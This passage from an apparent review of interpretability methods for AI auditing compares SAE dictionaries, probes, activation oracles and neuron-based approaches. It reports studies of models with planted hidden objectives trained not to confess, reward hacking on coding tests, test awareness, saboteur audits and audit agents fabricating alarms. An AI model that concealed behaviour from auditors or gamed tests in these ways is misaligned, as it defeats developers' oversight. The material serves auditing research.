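The comparison somewhat favours the new tool, because both of its halves began as copies of the target model and so already had some knowledge of the invented study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that an auditor of a production model would start from the same kind of copy. The tool also has limitations. A version trained on a later layer named specific biases but never mentioned reward models. The descriptions often contain false details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise auditors to rely on themes that recur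 over several tokens. The reconstructions explain 60–80% of the variance, and the remaining 20–40% could contain a signal that the descriptions omit.

Some misses came from where the agents searched, not from the units. Agents that could search only the pretraining text found the Oxford documents almost immediately. Agents with access to all the training data did worse because they expected the cause to be in the later stages of training and mostly searched there.

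### Dictionaries against simple classifiers

Auditors in the hidden-objective game don't know what they are looking for. Two groups of researchers tested dictionaries on an easier task, detecting a concept the auditor can already name.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests. They compared classifiers that read SAE entries with linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and learn the weights from labelled examples. The team hoped that a classifier based on a few interpretable entries would be less likely to learn accidental patterns. The requests included jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, and the hardest test used kinds of jailbreak absent from the training data. The linear probes were nearly perfect, and the SAE classifiers did worse. Partly because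 of this result, the team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

The probes' success shows that the activations contained the information in a form that a weighted sum could extract, but the dictionary's entries captured it less well. An auditor who monitored only those entries would have missed harmful requests that a simple classifier caught.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested SAE features in conditions where they ought to have an advantage: scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and a shift between the training and test examples. Adding SAE classifiers to a toolbox of other methods sometimes improved results on individual datasets, but not consistently. SAEs also looked promising for spotting spurious correlations and badly labelled datasets, until Kantamneni and colleagues found simple methods that did about as well. In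 *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that encouraging results misled them at first, and that the gains disappeared whenever they worked hard on the baseline.

Defenders of SAEs can fairly object that a probe needs labelled examples of what it detects, and nobody had labelled examples of "exploits beliefs about reward models" before somebody thought of it. Some results suggest that an SAE dictionary is more useful for open-ended discovery. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used dictionary entries to compare large collections of text, and found bigger differences than language models did by reading the same material, at between a half and an eighth of the cost. It also found trigger phrases that the model Tulu 3 had learned from its training data. *Data-Centric Interpretability* applied SAEs and language-model summaries to the same training runs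 of agents playing the strategy game Diplomacy. The SAEs found role-playing, garbled output and switches of language, while the summaries found bugs in the game environment and strategic behaviour.

Neither result helps much in establishing that a model is safe, though. A researcher exploring a dataset gains from every true discovery and loses little by missing a few others, but an auditor who approves a model has failed if they missed a dangerous behaviour. The Diplomacy result may even be a reason for auditors not to rely on a single method, since each method missed behaviours that the other found.

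### Agents with and without access to the internals

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison of auditing tools so far, *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret preference for one country's interests and made-up citations. Each version learned its behaviour from either example conversations or documents that described it. They then trained each version not to confess, using either a more effective or a less effective method. The combinations produced 56 target models.

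An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each target 16 times with each set of tools. It could always talk to the target, and most sets added one other tool. The agent made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. This criterion is generous, because a real auditor would have to work out which of the ten to believe.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used another language model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, and it needed no access to activations. The next two best tools, at 53.2% and 51.6%, also worked only through text.

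The SAE tool collected the target's activations on 50 generic prompts and listed the 50 most active entries at each token. It then discarded tokens whose entries did not share a theme, treating them as probable noise. This is a reasonable way to shorten the output, but it could also discard tokens where the dictionary had split a concept badly, because the fragments might look unrelated. The SAE tool helped little on any type of target.

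Averaged over all five tools that used the model's internals, the effect depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the target:

| Source of the planted behaviour | Training against confession | Change in success rate from internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Less effective | +6.7 points |
| Example conversations | Less effective | Under 1 point |
| Documents | More effective | −3.5 points |
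| Example conversations | More effective | −3.8 points |

Results varied widely between the tools in this average. One internal tool that pushed the target towards honesty lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%. The altered targets often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on those. On the targets in the first row, this tool scored 11 points below conversation alone, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51%.

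Activation oracles were among the best internal tools. These language models, which Karvonen and colleagues developed, answer questions in plain English about another model's activations. An auditor can ask about anything, not just features on a fixed list, but still has to think of the right question. The answers can also be unreliable. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question shifted scores by about 10%, and one oracle confidently gave an irrelevant explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers suspect their simple training method made both problems worse.

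A dictionary did help in one case, where the target was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE tool. The active dictionary entries concerned AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until the bias showed. Sheshadri and colleagues chose this example because the tool helped, so it doesn't show how often dictionaries help. On the same target, the agent succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles and in 15 of 16 with each of two text-based tools.

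Another target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The dictionary listed relevant entries, about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and code and never tested for the cheating. In the terms of the worked example, the entries covered the concept but the run failed to catch it, so a better agent might have succeeded with the same dictionary.

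The overall success rates don't distinguish between these two kinds of failure. While developing the tools, Sheshadri and colleagues used quick checks of whether a tool's output contained useful evidence about the planted behaviour. Researchers could estimate c by running such a check on every target, and estimate p by counting how often the agent used the evidence. A high c would be a reason to improve the agent, but if c were low, a better agent would only reach the dictionary's limit sooner.

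This evidence does not settle whether auditors should stop examining model internals, because the planted behaviours show up in text, which favours text-based tools. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier auditing game in which conversation alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. Text may also be revealing less of how models reason. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team now puts more effort into monitoring activations directly.

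### Audits that compare a model with its earlier self

An auditor who has both a fine-tuned model and the version it came from can narrow the search by comparing them. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) subtracted one model's activations from the other's, which requires no feature dictionary. Simple tools could then reveal the subject of the fine-tuning, and an agent that used the activation differences identified it significantly more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model.

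If narrow training leaves such obvious traces, tests with planted behaviours may be too easy. An auditor may find a planted loyalty more readily than one that emerged gradually during ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this may apply to their own targets.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses the network's own neurons as its list of features. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search selects relevant neurons using the passages that activate them most, automated descriptions of them, and the words their output vectors make more likely. The method needs no labelled examples.

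These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which is roughly what one would expect of a method without labels. For audits, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. They did this for models with backdoors (behaviours that appear only on a particular cue), models that became broadly misaligned after narrow training, and models that had picked up traits from another model's seemingly unrelated output. The comparison identified neurons behind the trained behaviour and helped an auditor find the planted behaviour.

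An auditor who examines all the neurons leaves no residual error in the MLPs, but most of the other sources of false negatives remain. A label can be wrong, and a concept can be spread over so many neurons that no single neuron stands out. The list also leaves out attention heads. Finally, the comparison needs an earlier version of the model without the behaviour, which an auditor may not have if the problem arose during the original training.

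Shone and Dunlap also examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. An auditor who only asked such a model questions could report that the knowledge was gone. In this study, access to the models' internals helped to show that it was still there.

### What a clean result supports

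A clean audit shows only that one auditor, using a particular set of units and prompts, found nothing of the kinds on the list. To draw a conclusion about the model, the auditor must know how often the same procedure finds such things when they are present.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's own procedure in this way. A person working with an automated agent identified all three models that had learned to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to conceal themselves, so Treutlein and colleagues conclude only that the audit would probably detect a current Claude model that was *overtly* trying to sabotage Anthropic. Three cases are limited evidence even for this, since a procedure that caught only 37% of such models would still catch all three about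 one time in twenty.

How much a clean result should reassure anyone depends heavily on the gaps in the list. Suppose 10% of models like the shopping assistant have some dangerous concept, and the auditor uses the dictionary from the worked example and never raises a false alarm. After five clean runs, the probability that this model has one is

(0.1 × 0.202) / (0.1 × 0.202 + 0.9) ≈ 2.2%

Further runs would barely change this figure. An auditor who forgot that the dictionary covers only 80% of the concepts would calculate a miss rate of 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, and put the remaining probability at 0.03%, about 80 times too low. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of interpretability. Here the false confidence comes entirely from treating repeated searches of one list as searches of the whole model.

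Developers might try to reduce misses by rewarding agents for finding problems, but this can make the findings unreliable. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026), agents with simple rewards learned to manufacture alarming results or to state conclusions they had not established. Rosu and Wang got better behaviour by having a judge compare pairs of investigations and by including targets with nothing planted in them. Leaving out these harmless targets made false alarms too common. A small Claude model trained with them matched the much larger Opus 4.6 on a combined measure of audit quality, realism and false alarms.

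A clean conversation is also weaker evidence of safety if the model recognised that it was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their autoencoder to look for this recognition in Claude Opus 4.6. They found it in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned it. The figure for ordinary coding sessions was 4%, which they treat as roughly the level of noise. But on one evaluation the method detected less recognition than the model openly expressed, apparently because they had sampled only 50 tokens from each long response.

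The auditor of the shopping assistant could defensibly report that five runs with this dictionary found no sign of favouritism on the prompts tested, that the same procedure found planted favouritism in, say, 16 of 20 test models, and that nobody knows how well it detects favouritism that was not planted. These findings would not justify the claim that the assistant has no favourite supplier.

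## Shared feature libraries and whether they fix the vocabulary

An auditor without much computing power will usually download a feature dictionary instead of training one. Audits that use the same dictionary share its gaps, no matter how many agents repeat them. A popular library could also make it harder for researchers to stop using its features if they come to doubt them.

### What the libraries provide

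Google DeepMind has published two large collections of dictionaries for its open Gemma models. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released the first, *Gemma Scope*, because the cost of training was limiting research outside industry. It contains more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity. It has more than 30 million entries, though many probably overlap. The work took over a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers a newer family of models and adds units that span several layers.

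| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | Gemma 2: every layer of the 2B and 9B models, three layers of the 27B | Gemma 3: every layer of five models, from 270M to 27B |
| Chat models | Three layers of the 9B model | A chat version of every dictionary |
| Transcoders | One set, for the 2B model | Every layer of every model |
| Units that span layers | None | Four layers of every model; all layers of the two smallest |
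| Who judged whether entries make sense | People and language models | A language model |

The website Neuronpedia lets people use such dictionaries without programming. Johnny Lin and Joseph Bloom announced it in March 2024 as a platform for speeding up research on SAEs. Its page for Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) offers steering, circuit tracing, SAE evaluations, data exports and an API. SAEBench provides standard tests for comparing SAEs, such as probing with a single dictionary entry, but several of its scores are too noisy to rank dictionaries reliably.

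A ready-made dictionary takes almost no effort to use. The instructions for Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, the part of the collection made for one chat model, show a single command that needs only the release name and the dictionary name.

Researchers who use these collections are easy to find, but their share of the field is hard to estimate. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) introduces sparse autoencoders and Gemma Scope 2 under one heading, as if the method and the product came together. Engels and colleagues, Patel and colleagues, and Parkhamchuk and Payne all studied Gemma 2 models, but this is weak evidence of dependence on the collections, since Gemma models are also small, open and convenient. Korznikov and colleagues also studied Gemma 2 2B but trained their own dictionaries.

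### The cost of replacing a dictionary

Replacing one dictionary takes a modest amount of compute. Lieberum and colleagues report that eight of Google's TPUv3 chips could process a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds when training a dictionary of 131,000 entries. At that speed, training on the 8 billion tokens they used for a dictionary of this size would take about 24 hours.

The whole collection is expensive to produce, partly because the activations take so much storage. Eight billion activations from one site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B fill about 100 tebibytes, and Lieberum and colleagues saved about 20 pebibytes in all. Storing that much would cost about $450,000 a month, assuming a price of $20 per terabyte per month.

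Costs rise faster for units that span layers, because the number of parameters in a cross-layer transcoder grows with the square of the number of layers. This is presumably why McDougall and colleagues trained such transcoders only for the two smallest models. A researcher who wanted to try one on the 27-billion-parameter model would need other funding to train it.

These costs are well documented. They may keep researchers using units they would otherwise drop. This is an inference, but a plausible one for anyone who needs units for every layer.

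Some ways of saving money on training also carry old entries into new dictionaries. McDougall and colleagues started their chat dictionaries from the base-model ones, and their multi-layer dictionaries from single-layer entries. One of the multi-layer dictionaries was a crosscoder, an SAE that reads several layers at once. After training, its directions were still fairly similar to its starting ones. McDougall and colleagues take this as a sign that the single-layer entries were already good approximations. It could also mean that training settled on a solution close to its starting point, which is a real possibility when many dictionaries fit the data about equally well. Training the same crosscoder from random values would help to tell the two explanations apart. Until somebody does, an entry that appears in both a single-layer dictionary and a multi-layer one started from it has less support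 than an entry that appears in two dictionaries trained separately.

A dictionary trained on one model can also look good enough to reuse on another. Lieberum and colleagues replaced activations in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B with reconstructions from base-model dictionaries. This harmed the model's predictions almost as little as using dictionaries trained on the chat model did. The base-model dictionaries reconstructed the activations slightly less well, and Lieberum and colleagues speculate that chat training adds some new features that have little effect on predicting the next token.

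An auditor may care about exactly those features, which could include the refusal features that SAEs trained on ordinary text tended to lack. The comparison also could not show what real conversations would have added, because even the dictionaries made for the chat model were trained on pretraining documents formatted to look like chats. McDougall and colleagues later used responses that the chat models had written.

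### Scores, tools and labels

The team that built Gemma Scope gives the clearest account of a metric keeping researchers working with one kind of unit. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it writes that it spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged its progress by how well a dictionary reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. New designs lowered this reconstruction error, but it was unclear what that meant for anything else. The team now thinks it made significant tactical errors and would have learned much faster by testing SAEs on tasks.

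SAEBench could have a similar effect on other groups. Its test of probing with one entry requires a list of entries to choose from. A natural language autoencoder describes activations in prose and has no such list, so it cannot get a score, while any new type of SAE can get one immediately. Whether this restriction has drawn much work away from other kinds of unit is conjecture.

The makers of a library also decide which units its users can find. McDougall and colleagues penalised entries that were active too often, and a strong version of the penalty removed every entry active more than 10% of the time. People who download the dictionary may never learn that its makers chose to exclude these entries. Their automated labelling system gave slightly better scores to rarer entries, so the penalty probably also makes a dictionary look more interpretable. But if a network uses some signal on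 every third token, a dictionary without frequent entries must split that signal up or leave it in the residual error.

Agents can inherit such choices through their tools, as documented for individual systems. HyVE, for example, had no way to report that a component on its list needed dividing. There are also counterexamples, such as the *AuditBench* agent, whose designers could swap its dictionary tool for others. The claim that limited tool sets hold back the whole field remains conjecture.

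The last route is training data. Language models may learn published labels during training and later repeat the same ideas when they label something new. This is also conjecture, although Claude can list most of the heads in the IOI circuit from memory, which shows that models do learn published interpretability results. Individual labels would be harder to carry over, because each belongs to a numbered entry in one dictionary, and the entry with the same number in another dictionary is unrelated.

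Published labels seem more likely to change a model's habits. A model trained on millions of short phrases about features may write another short phrase even when none fits. Researchers could test this by training two copies of an open model, one on published labels and one on unrelated text, and asking both to describe planted units that no short phrase fits.

### Two laboratories change direction

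Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from ambitious reverse engineering in 2025, after publishing the first Gemma Scope and while preparing the second, so its own library clearly did not lock it in. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives several reasons for the change. More capable models had made new safety questions possible to study, progress towards full reverse engineering had been disappointing, and most existing techniques struggled with large models acting over many steps. The team gave SAE research a lower priority but did not call SAEs useless. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk that December, Nanda, who leads the team, said SAEs were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses but worse than probes and steering vectors at detecting or changing a concept that researchers could already name.

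One of the team's main examples came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0% on Anthropic's tests for misalignment, largely because it was good at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers computed the vector difference between its activations on prompts about being tested and on prompts about talking to a real user, then subtracted that vector while the tests ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs did not do better than this simple vector.

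The example shows that a tool that takes little work to build can be more useful than a dictionary, but not that it found a truer unit. DeepMind's team notes that the vector might also have contained something related to misalignment, which could have caused the bad behaviour directly. The team doubts this, but the same kind of uncertainty applies to dictionary entries.

The post's discussion of error bears more directly on whether the ontology is right. Dictionaries leave a significant approximation error that "shows no signs of going away", although larger ones pick up concepts that smaller ones had left in the error. Overall, the team guesses that networks have some legible structure and a long tail of messy heuristics. If so, many dictionary entries could be sound even though no dictionary would ever explain the whole network.

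Anthropic changed direction a year later. Its team had long aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote that over the past year the team had turned towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing model cognition at different levels of abstraction. One reason he gives is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what the models were "thinking". Another is that the written reasoning of newer models may reveal less. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

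A team could have all these reasons even if its dictionaries were perfect. It could also be interested in other levels of abstraction because features are real but too small to explain a long episode of behaviour. Some people connected with Anthropic also kept developing dictionaries. In the June 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Der and colleagues, working in an Anthropic fellowship programme, presented a new kind of SAE that averages over whole turns of a conversation.

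Neuronpedia has changed too. It began as a platform for SAE research, but its menu now also lists natural language autoencoders. In October 2026, *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) linked to a Neuronpedia demonstration of the J++ lens, which reads concepts from a model's middle layers without a dictionary.

These events count against a strong version of the lock-in claim, that a shared library prevents people from working with anything else. They are weaker evidence that the field has left the old ontology, because steering vectors, linear probes and the J++ lens all rely on linear structure in the activations, as SAEs do. If a network stores some quantity along a curve, researchers could give up dictionaries entirely and still make the linear assumption that caused the problem.

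The pragmatic approach may also make a new ontology harder to develop. DeepMind's team tries to get a useful signal within two weeks when exploring an idea, and looks for a task that confirms any insight. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that nobody can predict how the most important scientific breakthroughs will be used, citing Newton and Darwin. A better set of units might also need years of work before it outperforms a probe on any task. The team accepts that some researchers should pursue open-ended science, but expects that more than enough will want to do so.

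### Who can afford to leave

Outside researchers can stop using dictionaries as easily as a large laboratory can if they switch to simpler methods. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* notes that simple techniques tend to need less computing power and infrastructure, which makes them particularly suitable for people outside AI companies. Researchers can compute a steering vector from a single pair of prompts. Shone and Dunlap used neurons, which come with any open model and need no further training.

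Moving to a different trained decomposition is much harder for academic groups. A large laboratory can store petabytes of activations and train hundreds of dictionaries, while an academic group may only be able to cover one layer. The group could show that its new units work better at that layer, but they couldn't replace the old collection in circuit tracing, which needs units at every layer. Other researchers would then have a good reason to keep using the old collection, even if they found the new units convincing.

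Free access also changes which method counts as simple. DeepMind's team advises researchers to try the simplest methods first, but adds that attribution graphs should be a standard tool for anyone who already has trained cross-layer transcoders. This is sensible advice for a single project, but across many projects it favours whichever decomposition someone has already trained.

The second Gemma Scope strengthened that advantage. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* appeared on 22 December 2025, three weeks after the team explained its change of direction. It acknowledges that the team had made fundamental SAE research a lower priority, and expresses the hope that others will still find the collection useful. It also recommends default dictionaries for most users and mentions that ARENA, a training course for AI safety researchers, will switch its teaching material to the new collection.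 Newcomers may therefore learn to work with units that the team behind them no longer considers a research priority. That could be reasonable, since a tool can still be useful when it is no longer worth improving, but the course would need to explain the difference.

How hard it is for an automated pipeline to change its vocabulary depends mainly on how its designers stored the results. A pipeline that files every finding under a model, a layer and an entry number can switch to a new SAE by changing a name and running again, but it has nowhere to put a circle that covers forty entries or a concept that several layers share. A pipeline that stores findings as predictions, such as "removing this part of the activation will stop the model from naming rivers", could test the same claim with almost any units. Agents should be able to rewrite findings as predictions easily, but somebody has to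 ask them to.

### Keeping a library open to revision

Storing activations makes it cheaper to change the units of analysis. Lieberum and colleagues calculate that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times less than generating them again. They add that generating activations as needed would be better if the exact training settings were known in advance, so storage is worth paying for when researchers expect to change those settings.

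Outsiders don't need all 20 pebibytes to check whether a rival set of units describes the same activations better. A sample of 10 million tokens, the amount Delphi uses for labelling, would be enough, though too little to train a large dictionary. For one site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the sample would take about 140 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Publishing the underlying text would also help. McDougall and colleagues took the user prompts for their chat dictionaries from public datasets, so others can generate similar responses. They trained their base-model dictionaries on text like Gemma 3's training data, which outsiders cannot reproduce as easily.

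Comparing several decompositions of the same model can show where they disagree. The second collection offers SAEs, transcoders and multi-layer dictionaries for the same model, and for some settings it includes dictionaries that differ only in their random seed. A user who finds an entry for flattery can therefore check whether it also appears under another seed. All of these are still sparse dictionaries, so they could share a mistake about what a unit is. Adding neurons would be useful because they do not depend on dictionary training, and they take no extra work to include.

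Few users will make such comparisons if they have to load each dictionary themselves. A website could show, next to each label, the feature's closest match in every other dictionary and how often the two are active on the same texts. An agent could receive the same information automatically and treat a feature without a close match as a weaker lead.

Labels also need a history, which could record the labelling model, its input texts, the score and any experiment that later contradicted the label. When an intervention overturns a label, as happened with "urgent medication reminders", replacing the label on the site doesn't correct the earlier reports that relied on it. If the site keeps both versions with their dates, a program can find those reports and mark them for review.

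Old libraries should stay available for the same reason. The page for Google's *Gemma Scope* still directs Gemma 2 users to the original collection, so others can repeat experiments that relied on it. Those experiments do not automatically carry over to Gemma 3, because the two collections belong to different models and number their entries separately. Researchers could match entries by running both models on the same texts and comparing when each entry is active. Unmatched entries would be good places to look for units that came from the dictionary rather than the network, although some would reflect real differences between the models.

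## The return to neurons in autumn 2026

Researchers who distrust every trained dictionary can still study a network's own neurons. This requires no second model, and everyone who downloads a network gets the same neurons. Most of the field had given up on neurons because so many looked polysemantic, but in autumn 2026 several groups argued that giving up on them had been a mistake. If they are right, the idea of features in superposition rests partly on a misreading of a few neurons, and researchers have spent years training dictionaries to separate features that were never very mixed. AI agents did some of the work behind this argument, so the episode also tests the optimists' claim that automation exposes bad units sooner.

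### Cammarata's working hypothesis

In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that a network's own mechanisms are its legible building blocks. He is a researcher at Goodfire who earlier, at OpenAI, helped establish the view he now rejects. He calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis, which is a fair description because much of the evidence consists of case studies and preliminary audits.

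The most famous polysemantic neuron is number 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. It responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers had studied it with feature visualisation, which adjusts an artificial image until the neuron responds as strongly as possible. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an article on the Chinese technology site 雷峰网 (Leiphone), explains that this misled them because the training set contained so many cats and dogs that the optimiser tended to add whiskers and fur, whatever the neuron was detecting. Cammarata's team kept the optimiser close to the activations that real photographs produce, and looked at what suppresses the neuron most. The neuron then appeared to detect V shapes, including a fox's pointed face, a jet of flame and the spray from a fireboat. Round things such as balls and wheels suppressed it.

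The labels "V shape" and "cats and cars" make different claims about the neuron. Only "V shape" predicts that a V-shaped flame will activate it and that a round face will not.

Cammarata also retracts the circuit that introduced many researchers to superposition. He and Chris Olah found it in 2019, and it appeared the next year in the paper *Zoom In*. A car detector seemed to spread its signal over a set of unrelated dog neurons, as if later layers could recover the car from that combination. Cammarata now reports that nothing in the network uses the combination. According to 雷峰网, automated agents helped trace gradients through the circuit and ablate parts of it. The "dog" neurons turned out to detect whether an object faces the camera squarely and has two symmetrical sides. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit with the structure that superposition would require.

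Two corrected examples were not enough to show that a whole layer could be interpreted, and almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had been easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the model with later architectural improvements, which engineers had designed to help deep layers learn. He did not change its size or its training data, yet 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. A shortage of neurons therefore probably did not make the original layer hard to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. A single neuron in a small version might respond to many kinds of car, while a larger version had separate neurons for particular kinds.

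He tested the shortage more directly by cutting layer 3b from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable, although superposition seems to predict ten uninterpretable mixtures, since signals in InceptionV1 cannot bypass this layer. One neuron had merged ten detectors for curves at different angles. This is good evidence about that layer, but under the superposition hypothesis, networks mainly pack together features that are rarely active at the same time, and curves and circles appear in most photographs. The thousands of rare facts in a language model would therefore be a harder test.

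For language models, the earlier evidence had looked even worse. When Cammarata and his colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 label the neurons of GPT-2 XL in 2023, they counted about 1.7% as interpretable by their most generous measure. His new estimates come from Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, in which a neuron's activation is a product of two terms:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here x is the residual stream, g and u are learned weights, and SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero. The neuron then multiplies a fixed vector w by a and adds the result to the residual stream. Since u · x can be negative, a can be too, and Cammarata counts the two signs as separate poles. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

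These numbers depend on how weak an activation one includes. One neuron activates most strongly on text about the *Titanic* and more weakly on text about other voyages and steam engines. Some of its activations seemed unrelated but anticipated the word "boat". The team's tool missed this because it examined only the preceding text. In sets that Cammarata studied more closely, counting strong activations, about 97% of cases were not arbitrary mixtures, though he notes that the samples were small. He asks readers to treat any such score as a rough guide.

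He attributes most of the remaining untidiness to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron grows offshoots during training, as a branch grows smaller branches. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these would call the neuron polysemantic.

This explanation could easily fit any mixture, since a long enough chain of associations can connect almost any two things. In another example, a neuron passes from rapeseed flowers through yellow objects, round objects and dogs in flower fields to broccoli. The claim about growth makes the idea testable, because copies of the network saved during training should show the neuron responding to "diy" before "do it yourself". Cammarata reports that the pattern holds wherever he has looked, but other researchers could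 check it on neurons they choose at random.

### Removing the weak activations

On 10 November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, published measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They name three ways neurons could have failed as units: single neurons might rarely play an identifiable role, take extreme values on inputs that no short description covers, or be impossible to describe precisely enough to predict when they fire.

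Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a small component called the router sends each token to a few of many separate MLPs, called experts. For each token, they kept the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the loss by only 2.9% relative to the intact model.

If the normal loss is 2.0, a rise of 2.9% lowers the probability the model gives the correct next token by about 6% on a typical token. But the loss is an average. If the rise all fell on one token in a hundred, the model would give the correct token there a probability about 330 times lower. An auditor who cared about rare behaviour would need to know which tokens had the higher loss.

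The result shows that most of the computation on a given token passes through relatively few neurons, but not that anyone can say what those neurons do. To investigate this, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these patterns into what they call modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode with overwhelmingly more causal effect than the rest. One neuron for Colorado also has a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

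### Descriptions written by agents

Agents then experimented on individual neurons and described them in ordinary language. Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in several ways, and the difficulty of each test depends on its baseline.

In the detection test, a judge model reads a description and predicts whether the neuron will fire in a given passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the comparison passages were random text. Guessing would score 50% if half of the passages contain a firing, so the descriptions clearly carry information. But random text makes the test easy, as it did for the labels of dictionary entries, and the description "American states" would probably score about as well as "Colorado".

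Simulation is more demanding. The experimenters ablate the neuron, which harms the model's predictions. They then insert activations that a model has guessed, token by token, from the description alone, and measure how much of the harm disappears:

share restored = (L_ablated − L_simulated) / (L_ablated − L_ceiling)

L_ceiling is the loss after the greatest repair that the test allows. For strong activations, the descriptions restored 73% of the damage that could be repaired. For example, if ablation raised the loss from 2.00 to 2.10 and the best possible repair brought it back to 2.02, restoring 73% of the repairable 0.08 would bring the loss to about 2.04 and undo 58% of the total damage. Still, unlike simulation scores based on correlation alone, this test requires a description to predict activations that affect the model's output.

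In the last test, a model read a neuron's description and wrote new text meant to activate the neuron. The text produced stronger activations than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is impressive evidence that the descriptions capture what a neuron responds to most. It is weaker evidence that they cover everything a neuron responds to, since a model could activate the Colorado neuron at record strength without learning that it also responds to tornadoes.

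Tigges and colleagues report that a neuron's strongest firings matter most to the model and are also the ones they can describe most precisely. This makes the approach practical, but it also means that the headline results cover the firings that are easiest to describe.

### What a neuron adds to the text

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) classified neurons by what they contribute to the output, not only by the texts that make them fire. Both were at Anthropic, Shone through its fellowship programme. They read each neuron's output vector with the Jacobian lens (J-lens), which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in July in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

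The J-lens estimates which words a vector at a middle layer disposes the model to produce. Nudge the residual stream at layer ℓ, and the activation at the final layer moves in response. Averaged over many texts and positions, that response is a matrix Jℓ. Multiplying by the matrix U, which turns final activations into scores for each token, gives the readout for a neuron's output vector w:

word scores = U Jℓ w

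One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on a question about a password-cracking tool and on a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. The lens shows that it adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the evangelist, although judged by its inputs alone it would look like a clear case of polysemanticity. An existing automated description, based on when the neuron activates, does not mention John.

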